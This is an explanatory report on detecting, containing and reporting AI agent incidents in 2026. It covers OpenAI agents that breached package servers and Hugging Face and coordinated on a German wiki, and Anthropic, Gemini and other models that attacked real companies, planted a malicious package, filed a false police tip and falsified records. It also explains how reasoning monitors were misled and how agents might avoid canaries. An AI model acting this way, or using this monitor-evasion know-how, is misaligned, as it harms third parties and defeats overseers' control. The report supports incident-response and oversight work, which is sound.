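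An incident would then be "any event which weakens a claim" in the case. Suppose the developer has claimed that its model cannot help a non-expert intercept and alter the communications of critical infrastructure. After release, the developer discovers that someone is using the model to learn how to carry out this attack on an electricity substation. The claim is false, so the developer must report the event even if the attack doesn't interrupt the power supply.

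Ortega proposes writing cases in advance to address the vagueness of the OECD's definition of a hazard. He imagines an incident team learning that its system will be used to strengthen an attack that floods a water treatment plant's computers with traffic. The team has no expert on water systems on call, so to apply the OECD's test, its members must guess whether the attack "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. If they had written a case in advance, they would already have done much of the thinking.

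His regime has three phases:

1. In the preparatory phase, the developer writes the case and so settles in advance what will count as an incident.
2. In the rapid response phase, the developer notifies a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering an incident. The notice briefly describes what led up to it, its effects and the measures taken so far. The agency coordinates emergency containment if that is needed.
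3. In the hardening phase, the agency may investigate the cause, with access to documents and to the model. It can then order all relevant developers to improve their safety and security procedures, including those that had no incident.

Ortega cites two precedents for the 24-hour limit. US laboratories have 24 hours to report an organism that escapes containment, and nuclear operators have between one and 24 hours to report an incident, depending on its severity. He accepts that a developer may understand little of an incident after a day, but thinks the agency may need to act before the incident is fully understood.

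Developers would write the claims that determine what counts as an incident, which is a weakness of this approach. Ortega acknowledges that they would have an incentive to claim as little as possible, and suggests that the agency could review each case to make sure it contains broad claims, such as the absence of unacceptable cyber risk. But broad claims are vague, and deciding whether an event weakens one is not much easier than deciding whether the event could plausibly lead to harm. Ortega also doesn't specify how strong the evidence has to be.

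His regime also covers only models released to the public, though he says that developers could in principle write cases for internal use. The unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026 took place during training or evaluation, so the proposal as written would have missed most or all of them. The method is still useful, because a developer could write a similar case for a test environment, with claims such as "agents in this environment cannot reach the internet". The first agent to reach the internet would prove that claim false.

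### The dispute over "rogue"

Many news outlets described OpenAI's agents as "going rogue". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, objected to the phrase. Common Dreams quotes her as writing that "rogue" and "loss of human control" lead to "groupthink". She thinks people confuse autonomy with a faulty reward function, the measure of success a model is trained to pursue. OpenAI had given the models the task and the access. She added that very few people understand how limited sandboxes are, or what tools developers give their agents.

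Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Institute, drew a different lesson from the same facts. He agreed that the model was trying to do well in an exam and that no malevolent attacker was involved. But he emphasized that "The AI itself was the attacker", and concluded that an AI can cause harm even when nobody misuses it. He wanted the government to be able to see what developers are building before they release it.

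Much of the record supports Khlaaf. OpenAI had removed several safeguards and let tens of thousands of agents share one server. Saying the agents went rogue makes these decisions sound like bad luck. But her description of a task that the models were "directed and given access to do" is incomplete, because some agents acknowledged in writing that Hugging Face was out of bounds.

One side is largely addressing the cause of an incident, and the other the event itself. A control incident can be a step the agent wasn't instructed to take and also the result of bad engineering. The agencies' examples include an agent "exploiting a weakness introduced by human error", so an incident still meets the definition if the developer's carelessness led to it. The definition also doesn't require anyone to establish the agent's intent. A report that used it could first record what the agent did, without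 using the word "rogue", and leave blame to the investigation.

How a company labels an event can affect whether outsiders learn of it. In Global Security Mag's *Der von OpenAI nicht offengelegte Vorfall mit Agenten ist ein Zugangsproblem*, a security vendor claims that OpenAI first classed one agent event as misalignment rather than a security incident, and that the event became known only when researchers published their findings. The claim needs caution because it comes from a vendor, but the mechanism is plausible. If only the security team has a procedure for external disclosure, the company won't tell outsiders about events it files as strange model behaviour.

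### Hugging Face under the five triggers

The table shows how each trigger would have applied to the events at OpenAI and Hugging Face between May and July 2026. The entries are judgements, because none of these triggers was binding on OpenAI in this form at the time.

| Trigger | First event to meet it | When OpenAI could have reported | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm done | 11 July: an agent extracts confidential data from Hugging Face. | 20 July, four days after Hugging Face told the public. | The agents' use of a Modal customer's workspace on 9 July may already count as harm to property. |
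| Control incident | By 26 May: agents use a flaw in OpenAI's package server to reach the internet, which was forbidden. | Late May, when an OpenAI team noticed. | The first internet access may not have been "significant". The takeover of the server on 26 June clearly was. |
| Near miss, in the US sense | 12 May: an agent leaves a note for others on the package server, and others follow. | Late May, when the team noticed the message board. | Notes about a missing file may not have made an incident foreseeable. |
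| Capability finding | 26 June: agents gain administrator rights over the package server. | After 4 July, when responders discovered this. | OpenAI was testing for hacking ability and may have expected it. |
| Weakened safety case | None that is certain under Ortega's proposal. By 26 May, if the case had covered testing. | Late May, in the wider version. | About 5% of the attacking agents ran on a public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a case for that model might have contained a relevant claim. |

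With a harm trigger, an authority would have learned nothing that it could not already have read in the news. A boundary trigger could have led to a report more than six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. The wider version of Ortega's trigger would have applied at about the same time, for the same reason.

An early trigger helps only if the staff who see the event recognise it. In late June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised letting the run continue. A written definition of an incident might have changed that advice, but it would have made little difference to leaders who did not yet know that the agents were exchanging messages.

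The case also shows why Sidhu and colleagues list counting incidents among the open problems. They ask when an incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. OpenAI's agents reached the internet in May, took over a server in June, attacked Hugging Face in July and then attacked OpenAI's own cloud. This could be one incident lasting two months or at least four separate incidents. Counting by agent would give about 700 incidents for Hugging Face alone. For an authority, the sensible unit is one continuing case, with a new report each time the agents reach a new organisation or defeat a new control. Otherwise a developer could report the message board in May and treat the July break-in as a detail of the same case.

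### Separating a notable event from noise

Whether an event counts as an incident under the US definition depends largely on the word "significant". OECD's *Name it to tame it* suggests describing the size of a harm by whom it affects, how far it spreads, whether anyone can reverse it and whether it could recur. These criteria also apply to events without harm, with some additions for agents. The following questions would let a developer's staff sort most events on the day they find them.

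1. Did a control fail, or did it hold?
2. Did the agent's action reach a person or system outside the organisation running it?
3. Can anyone undo the result? An engineer can restore a deleted file, but nobody can recall a copied password or a set of leaked weights.
4. Did the agent interfere with its logs, its monitor or the means of stopping it, or try to deceive a person?
5. Has the same thing happened in other runs?
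6. If something stopped the agent, was it a safeguard built for that purpose, or luck?

A yes to the second or fourth question should be enough for a report. For other events, a reasonable rule is to report when two of the remaining answers are bad. These thresholds are judgements, and an authority would want to adjust them after reading its first hundred reports.

Under this rule, if a coding agent asks once for a forbidden file and is refused, the request is logged but does not count as an incident. The British agent that tried to plant malicious code is reportable on two grounds, because it reached an outsider and tried to deceive him, and only his refusal stopped it. The visa applications qualify because they reached a government website, even though little came of them. The first note on OpenAI's package server, on 12 May, would not have qualified. Within two weeks the behaviour would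 have qualified, because other agents had copied it and some had got through to the internet, which meant that it had recurred and a control had failed.

None of the questions is about why the agent acted. Eurasia Review says a near-miss record should separate observed behaviour from researchers' hypotheses about what the agent intended, and warns that an agent's fluent explanation of its own conduct cannot replace tool logs and network records. Staff can usually find out within hours whether a control failed, but OpenAI and the outside researchers still gave different motives for the July attack six weeks later.

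## How a developer finds an incident and contains it

The guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026 contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations whose agents work through long tasks with little human supervision. National Law Review sets them out in five stages:

- Prepare: (1) build technical controls, and (2) get the organisation and its staff ready to respond.
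- Detect: (3) monitor for unexpected activity, and (4) test the monitors and protect them from the agents.
- Respond: (5) collect and analyse evidence, and (6) shut down the unwanted activity.
- Recover: (7) verify containment before restarting.
- Report: (8) coordinate with affected parties, (9) notify the government, and (10) share information with the public.

The agencies published this list after a summer of incidents, so most of the steps can be compared with real cases. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published the fullest record. It released findings in July, revised them in September and added milder cases in October.

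### Anthropic's search of its old test runs

OpenAI's 21 July announcement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to look for similar events in its own files. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July. Staff found suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all cyber evaluations. By the next day they had identified three incidents, involving six runs.

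In each run, Claude had to break into a machine in a fictional network and retrieve a flag. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, which shared its name with a real company's web domain. It attacked the real company instead, extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
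- Claude Mythos 5 found a fictional company's instructions to install a software package that did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for the Python programming language. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to go further into that company's infrastructure.
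- An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application by well-known methods. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic found a batch of runs with internet access that its earlier review had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target. Anthropic reported on 9 September that it had then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 1.9%, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

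### Setting each agent's limits

Before the run, the operator defines what the agent may do and which systems it may access. The agencies recommend giving the agent only the access its task needs, using machines that the operator discards after one run, and blocking every network address that is not on an allowlist. Required traffic should pass through a monitored gateway. According to The Vanguard USA, a run should start only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.

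A written scope lets people who later review the agent's actions compare them with what it was allowed to do. Anthropic's prompts in the July cases told Claude that it had no internet access but did not limit where it could look for the flag. Anthropic thinks a clear list of permitted systems would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

Written limits also have gaps. In July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and making destructive submissions, according to Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*. They did not mention ordinary forms. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and Claude used the page's tip form to tell the police that it recalled seeing someone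 who matched the description. The page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

A more precise instruction might have prevented that tip, but a model can still violate a precise instruction. In another evaluation, the same model was told to stop before the final submission of a form. It submitted the form several times, apparently expecting one more confirmation page.

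The operator needs technical barriers as well as instructions, and has to test those barriers. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the machines were online, but they could have found out by trying to open an outside web page from inside the sandbox. The agencies advise operators to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". An allowlist can also fail through a route it permits, as happened with OpenAI's package server.

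Practice 2, which covers the people involved, recommends severity scores, drills, outside auditors and a way for outsiders to report trouble. Drills might have helped the OpenAI staff who let the ExploitGym run continue in June.

### Keeping a record the agent cannot alter

The agencies want time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that let an investigator reconstruct an agent's steps, including its tool calls, written reasoning and any actions that a control blocked. Blocked actions matter because they may be the only trace of a near miss. The agent should have no access to the logs.

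With such a record, a developer can find an incident long after the test. Anthropic discovered its January break-in in August. Developers can't do a later search without a record, and things other than an agent can also damage one.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases up to June 2026 in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review, but no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs. That finding is less reassuring after the July attack on Hugging Face, in which some of the agents falsified recorded results of their own actions.

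Developers can also switch off their own records by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a setting meant only for internal use disabled both the filters against help with biological weapons and the logging of suspicious exchanges on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. This lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected roughly 50,000 people with access. No agent had misbehaved, but the same fault in a test environment would leave a developer with no alerts and a false impression that nothing had happened. An operator can guard against this by sending a harmless test event through the system every day and checking that it appears in the log.

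The developer's log also covers only one side of an intrusion. Mitiga's co-founder points out in TechRadar that the agencies name four layers to monitor: the model, the software that runs it, the host computer and the network. They leave out accounts, access tokens and permissions, which an agent uses to act on other people's systems. The receiving system logs their use independently of the agent. The July case supports his point, because identifying the source required evidence from both Hugging Face and OpenAI.

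### Monitoring actions and written reasoning

Some monitors work live and can block an action, while others check transcripts afterwards. Participants in a NIST workshop said conventional security tools are not enough on their own, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Those tools may not detect a change in a model's behaviour or an unauthorised action by an agent with valid credentials.

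Monitoring an agent's actions shows what it did, but a single command often looks innocent. For example, publishing a software package is routine work for a programmer. The agent's written reasoning can show what the package is for, sometimes before the agent publishes it. But models do not write down everything that shapes their actions, and Anthropic says that improving monitoring becomes harder as models advance. A developer should therefore expect to rely on written reasoning less over time, and should not assume that nothing is wrong because the reasoning contains no sign of a problem.

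Anthropic tested whether its current monitors would have caught the first three incidents:

| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| New live monitors that block actions | Caught such behaviour reliably |
| Cyber classifiers from Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Classifiers that block dangerous autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code | Would have blocked two |
| New monitors that read written reasoning after the run | Would have missed the Mythos 5 incident |

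In the last case, Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this and concluded that nobody was being harmed. This monitor would therefore have let through the incident that Anthropic considered the most serious. A monitor that first judged the actions without the agent's commentary would be harder to mislead in this way.

The good results also warrant some caution, because Anthropic already knew the cases when it ran the tests. In the harder test recommended in Practice 4, people and AI systems deliberately try to get past the monitors. Practice 4 also includes a warning that an agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor that reads it.

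### Placing canaries

A canary is a planted file, credential or page that no legitimate task would involve. The agencies suggest canaries for detecting agents that have gained access outside their bounds. For example, if an operator leaves a fake administrator password on a package server, an attempt to use it means that an agent has gone through files it should have left alone. The alarm works without anyone having to interpret the agent's reasoning.

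Canaries produce few false alarms if the operator puts them in the right place. They would be useless inside a hacking exercise, because the agent's task there is to hunt for passwords. They belong just outside the exercise, on shared servers and the operator's own network.

An untriggered canary is only weak evidence that an agent has stayed contained. The agent can leave by a route that has no canary, as the research model might have done while scanning its 9,000 targets. Capable agents may also recognise a decoy. Mythos 5 treated real systems as staged, and an agent that looks for signs of staging could avoid the decoys. In no published account of the 2026 incidents did a canary lead to the discovery, so the case for using canaries rests on reasoning and on their long use in ordinary network security.

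### Reviewing the alerts

Serious incidents occur in few runs, which makes alerts hard to review. Six problem runs in 141,006 is one in 23,501.

Suppose a monitor catches 99% of problem runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. No real monitor has been shown to achieve these rates. With six problem runs and 141,000 harmless ones, it would flag about six problem runs (0.99 × 6 = 5.94) and 141 harmless ones (0.001 × 141,000). Of these roughly 147 alerts, about 4% would be real. Reviewers would dismiss roughly 24 false alarms for every real one, and might well come to expect the next alert to be false.

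A team can read 147 transcripts, but it will take time because the runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. At the scale of the September search, the same false-alarm rate would produce about 481,000 alerts. Anthropic had to use Claude to review what its first scan flagged.

Reading a random sample of runs avoids dependence on a monitor but misses too much. A random 10% sample has a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of including at least one of the six runs, but a much lower chance of including a run from all three incidents. Four of the runs belonged to one incident, so the sample has a 34% chance of including at least one of them. The other two incidents had one run each, and the sample has a 10% chance of including each run. Multiplying these three probabilities gives a chance of about one in 290 of finding all three incidents.

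Six cases are also too few to show how good a monitor is. A monitor that catches 61% of problem runs would have about a one-in-twenty chance of catching all six. There may also have been more than six cases, since Anthropic's review had already overlooked one batch of transcripts. Developers can get a better estimate by planting staged incidents among ordinary runs and counting how many the monitor and the reviewers find.

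Once an alert looks real, someone has to decide what it means. *Why did my model do that?*, a study of model forensics, investigates cases in which models cheated, deceived or deliberately underperformed. It argues that investigators need methods that can clear a model as well as incriminate it. The agencies recommend that humans verify the key facts and that a model from a different family cross-check the analysis. To make the first decision, though, a reviewer only needs to know whether the agent crossed a limit and whether it is still running.

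### Stopping the run

The agencies advise operators to shut down the affected run automatically, pause similar agents, and revoke any credentials the agents obtained. The shutdown rules should also apply when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. Otherwise the agent would keep running without reliable monitoring.

The reason to automate this is speed. According to MeriTalk, participants in the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. Mythos 5's package did its damage in about an hour. False alarms are also easier to tolerate with an automatic stop than with human review. With the assumed monitor, the automatic stop would interrupt 141 harmless runs out of 141,000, and the developer could repeat them.

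Switching off one machine may not be enough. An agent with access to several services can leave credentials, copies of its tools or scheduled programs on any of them, and a second agent may pick these up, as happened at OpenAI. Responders have to check every service the agent could reach, cancel its passwords and tokens, and look for anything that could restart its activity. They cannot undo what has already happened outside the developer's network. For example, fifteen systems had run the malicious package by the time PyPI's own security software removed it.

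The fourth Anthropic incident had a simpler fault. According to Anthropic, the early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. An agent that faces an impossible exercise needs a way to end the run or call a person, and it should not lose points for doing so. This control is easy to add and would address a cause common to many of these cases, since OpenAI's agents were also working on exercises they could not solve when they turned to Hugging Face.

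### Preserving the evidence, and what it changed

Under Practice 5, developers should keep whatever an investigation needs of the model's weights, the intermediate versions saved during training, the test environment and the logs. A transcript records a single run, but with the weights and the environment, investigators can run the model again from a chosen point and see whether it does the same thing. They need to repeat this many times, because a model may act differently under similar conditions.

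Anthropic's account of its own incidents changed when it did this. On 30 July it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. Anthropic thought the main fault lay in how the tests were set up, and less in what the models were inclined to do.

Several facts support that explanation. The prompt gave the models false information about the internet and no list of permitted targets. The connection was open, so they did not have to break out. Exercises of this kind often contain realistic details, so a target's realistic appearance was weak evidence that it was real. The models also stuck to the assigned task and did not hide their actions. McKerchar had called OpenAI's disclosure more a story about containment than about an attacker, and in *When AI doesn’t know the target is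 real* he drew the same lesson from Anthropic's. Anthropic still thinks the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

The models' conduct fits the explanation less well. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then decided the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. To get an email address for its PyPI account, it tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number.

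The experiments Anthropic published on 9 September weakened the explanation further. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the environment was real did not meaningfully change what the model did until that evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw single results from the run, without the preceding context, were much more likely to identify a real system. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. Anthropic also found recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a task.

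The research model that stopped attacking had been the encouraging case in July. It kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

In a replica of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did so roughly 30% of the time. These rates may not carry over to real systems, because the replica was a simulation and the newer models acted only after stating that it was one. Anthropic could not find a single root cause in the training. METR has agreed to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks.

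Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access, so misconfiguration cannot explain that case.

The faulty set-up explains how the models could reach real companies, but not why some continued once they had good reason to think the companies were real. A developer that accepted the July explanation would have repaired its sandboxes without addressing the models' behaviour. An early incident report should therefore give the facts and mark the cause as provisional.

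### Telling those affected

The agencies ask developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those it only passed through, and to share timelines and transcripts with their responders. They also ask for voluntary reports to NIST and the NSA, beyond what the law requires.

Victims often can learn of an incident only from the developer. Anthropic identified its first three reported incidents on 24 July and sent notices on 27 July. When it reported the incidents, it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The third was harder to reach.

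Milder cases took longer. @IT's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* lists four kinds of unintended action that Anthropic described in a report of 9 October: running commands on outside servers, submitting real forms, getting around restrictions on data, and using link shorteners to evade limits on Claude's own web tools. In one case, after a university's analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the site and used it to run the calculation on the university's server. In another, a researcher was using Mythos 5 internally when it obtained a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried a database that normally charges a fee.

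A research model submitted a government agency's real form instead of a practice copy, but the report did not name the agency. The State Department separately confirmed 20 visa applications. A connection between the two accounts is likely but unconfirmed, since PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) quotes no statement that links them.

The table adds a case of OpenAI's, a breach of the Australian government's portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

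| Case | Event | Discovery | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July 2026 | 28 September, 72 days later | 7 October, 81 days after the event |
| Visa forms on a live State Department site (Anthropic) | 19 in August 2025, one in May 2026 | Late September 2026 | 8 October, more than 13 months after the first forms |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June 2026 | August | 10 September, 84 days after the event |

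Some of these dates are more certain than others. The Philadelphia police dated the notice to 7 October, while @IT dated it to 8 October, after Anthropic had finished its technical checks. A State Department official gave the dates of the visa forms, which show that most of the forms were much older than Hoefer's account suggests. The White House said that Anthropic discovered the whole group of incidents in "late September", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. TechRadar supports the 84-day interval for Medicare, but the individual dates are provisional.

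In the two Anthropic cases, nearly all the delay came before discovery. A law that required notice within 24 hours of discovery would have brought the Philadelphia notice forward by about eight days, but the developer could have shortened the other 72 only by reading its transcripts sooner. In the Medicare case, by contrast, between 10 and 40 days passed after OpenAI found the breach, depending on the day in August, and a deadline for notice could have removed most of that delay.

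The police called the delay "unacceptable", although their spam filter had caught the tip and no investigator saw it. Anthropic had reason to check the facts before contacting them, but nine days is a long time when a short provisional message could have been enough. According to the police, Anthropic had stopped the test process responsible for the tip when it found the message.

The table can include only incidents that somebody found. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that an expert whom Reuters consulted suspects leading companies have had others that remain undetected or undisclosed. He gives no count, but Anthropic kept finding new cases as it widened its own searches.

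### Restarting after checks

Before restarting, the operator should rebuild the environment from copies it knows to be clean, repair or report the weaknesses the agent used, and confirm that the monitors, logs, allowlists and shutdown mechanisms work. The agencies also suggest replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would detect it. Someone then has to record the decision to resume and the remaining risk.

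These checks covered too little in OpenAI's July restart. Within about a day, agents had a new message board on the rebuilt package server. A test that replayed the June takeover might have passed, because OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about. Operators also need to let testers, or agents in a fully isolated copy, search for routes nobody has used yet.

If the incident happened during training, the developer may need to correct the model itself. The agencies recommend a recovery that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect. Resuming training unchanged may keep rewarding the shortcut that caused the incident. Penalising the model whenever a monitor raises an alarm may teach it to avoid triggering the alarm while continuing the behaviour.

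After the October findings, Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards worked. It moved some tests offline and rebuilt others. When Anthropic tested the new blocks, they stopped every case in the report, according to *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026). Anthropic also added a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests. This exercise resembles the conditions of the original incidents more closely than its earlier tests did. One drawback of the cutoff is that a model tested only offline will first have live internet access when staff or customers use it.

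## How researchers, website owners and journalists have found incidents

People outside an AI company cannot read its agents' transcripts. They rely on traces that agents leave elsewhere, such as edits to a public website or requests in a server's log, or on what a contractor knows about a test. Several incidents in 2026 became public this way, including one that OpenAI's staff had apparently noticed 75 days earlier.

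### The message board on a German wiki

In late August 2026, four researchers from a group known as the Nightingale collective found thousands of messages between AI agents on DseWiki, a 25-year-old German-language wiki for software developers. People had edited the site only 20 times in the previous decade. According to Reuters, the researchers had been searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agent behaviour. collusion.wiki published their analysis, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, on 4 September.

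The researchers worked out the task from the messages. Each agent had to answer a series of questions, usually five, by looking things up on the web. In one example, the agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, waited about 43 minutes, and then had only 65 seconds for a follow-up. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so an agent that could read another's notes could reply immediately.

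The agents were supposed to read the web without writing to it. Their environment allowed only GET requests, the type a browser uses to fetch a page, according to iXBT's *Немецкая википедия была лишь «верхушкой айсберга»* (2026). Most websites require a different type of request to change a page, but DseWiki also accepted edits by GET.

According to Willison's timeline, agents posted test edits on another wiki on 11 May and their first lists of links on DseWiki on 24 May. Activity jumped on 16 June, and agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week. They stopped on 22 June but resumed briefly on 1 and 2 July.

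The site's moderator had noticed what looked like spam on 2 June and spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages by hand, according to Business Today (2026). iXBT reports that the moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while nearly 400 new ones appeared. When an agent worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, it made a backup page whose name started with "ZZZ". Agents also registered a username almost identical to an administrator's, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*. The moderator saw the activity almost three months before the researchers did, but had little reason to connect it with an AI company.

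The wiki keeps a history of edits, so the researchers could rebuild the deleted pages. After excluding what human users had written, they counted about 18,000 agent posts across several sites, most of them among the roughly 17,000 edits on DseWiki. The number of agents is less certain. The posts carry more than 3,700 names, but the agents chose these themselves, and one agent could have used several. Some short messages may also be missing, since the wiki reliably saves only edits longer than 64 characters.

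TechSpot noted at the time that nobody had independently confirmed the link to OpenAI. The researchers relied on four kinds of evidence, each of which has another possible explanation.

| Evidence | What the researchers found | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Agents called themselves "OpenAIResearcher" and the like. | Anyone can type a name. |
| Source of the edits | 98.5% came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses heavily. | Azure rents computers to the public. |
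| Page requests | Within minutes of an edit, the tool that fetches web pages for ChatGPT usually read the same page. | Any ChatGPT user can make the tool fetch a page. |
| Visitors | From 21 June, people visited from 13 addresses registered to OpenAI and from 42 others that behaved similarly. | Staff might have been looking at somebody else's agents. |

An impostor could have faked the first three with some effort. The visits are stronger evidence, because a visitor normally needs access to a company's network to use its addresses, and because the agents stopped the day after the visits began.

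OpenAI sells access to its models, so a customer could have run these agents. The researchers thought this unlikely. The activity lasted six weeks and would have been expensive for an outsider, they could not find the tasks in any public benchmark, and OpenAI's safeguards for customers would probably have blocked some of the attacks that agents tried on the site. They could not tell whether the agents were in training or under evaluation. They also had only the posts, without the agents' written reasoning, which might have explained them.

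If the researchers are right about who the visitors of 21 June were, some OpenAI staff had seen agents exchanging messages on a public website three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Yet the company's incident-response leaders still did not know in early July that agents were communicating. The researchers believe that different agents carried out the July attack, and they point out that the August reports by OpenAI and METR never explicitly mention the wiki.

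An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident. The spokesperson said the company had acted in good faith and disclosed relevant incidents. OpenAI disputed that the activity was hacking, according to the AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki* entry, then confirmed on X that the agents were its own. dpa-AFX reports that OpenAI did not address the details but announced a new policy for disclosing incidents less serious than a conventional cyberattack.

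Publication led other people to search for similar messages. The Indian Express's *OpenAI agents target obscure sites, Anthropic reveals 4th hacking incident* (2026) reports that they found some on sites including a chemistry wiki, a wiki about cognitive games and the personal websites of two Polish technology workers. OpenAI replied that it had found nothing else "matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face". That is consistent with the findings, since a message board on an abandoned website is plainly less severe than a break-in.

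### Gemini and Meta's model in Irregular's tests

Irregular supplied the test environments that let Claude reach real companies, and in May 2026 its environments also let Google's model Gemini reach real companies. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Gemini guessed a password to get into that company's service. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that the other break-ins began with web searches for the company's name. Through these searches, Gemini found public repositories that contained other companies' credentials, and it used those credentials to enter more systems.

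Google learned of this about two months later. Irregular said that it had notified "all relevant labs" in late July, around the time Anthropic was finding its own cases (TechRadar, *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*, quoting CNBC). Google says it made sure that the three companies knew, and Hindustan Times reports that Google also notified authorities, but does not name them. On 14 August, Irregular published an account of what had gone wrong. The account did not give a total number of incidents, according to Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026).

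The public learned of the Gemini break-ins on 18 September, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported them and Google confirmed them the same day. AFP's *Google's Gemini AI carried out cyberattacks, guessed passwords* (2026) credits the *Journal* with the first report. The newspaper's enquiries therefore probably prompted the confirmation, although Google may have been planning its own announcement. By then Google had known about the break-ins for about seven weeks. The *Journal* made public an incident that Irregular, Google and the affected companies had kept among themselves, whereas the Nightingale researchers discovered one themselves.

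Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that the model thought the websites were part of the test and that it stopped in all three cases. Outsiders would need the transcripts to check these claims. Anthropic's research model had also stopped, but it kept attacking in most reruns.

Meta's case is less well documented. Blaze Media, a partisan outlet, names Meta among the developers whose models attacked real organisations through Irregular's environments. onyxdigital, a personal blog, lists one Meta incident alongside Anthropic's first three and traces all four to the same fault. Its main point is that each developer disclosed its incidents separately, so readers could see the shared cause only by reading the disclosures together.

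Irregular said that the Gemini case was "the same issue" as those already reported and not "a materially separate incident". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, had already accused the company of making several break-ins sound like one. One fault affected several victims, so the right way to count incidents depends on why they are being counted. An engineer preventing a repeat can treat the cases together, but each company that Gemini entered needed to be told about its own systems.

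### The agents on Epoch AI's website

Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks progress in AI and runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. In October 2026, agents being tested by another organisation, Trajectory Labs, targeted Epoch AI's website. According to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, agents probed the site and impersonated staff in three events, but did not reach any private data.

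Trajectory Labs tested whether agents would break rules when given an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to ten FrontierMath problems that did not exist, and allowed them to look on Epoch AI's site, according to Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*. It repeatedly instructed the agents never to give up or stop, GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports. Nobody told them to break into anything or pose as someone else.

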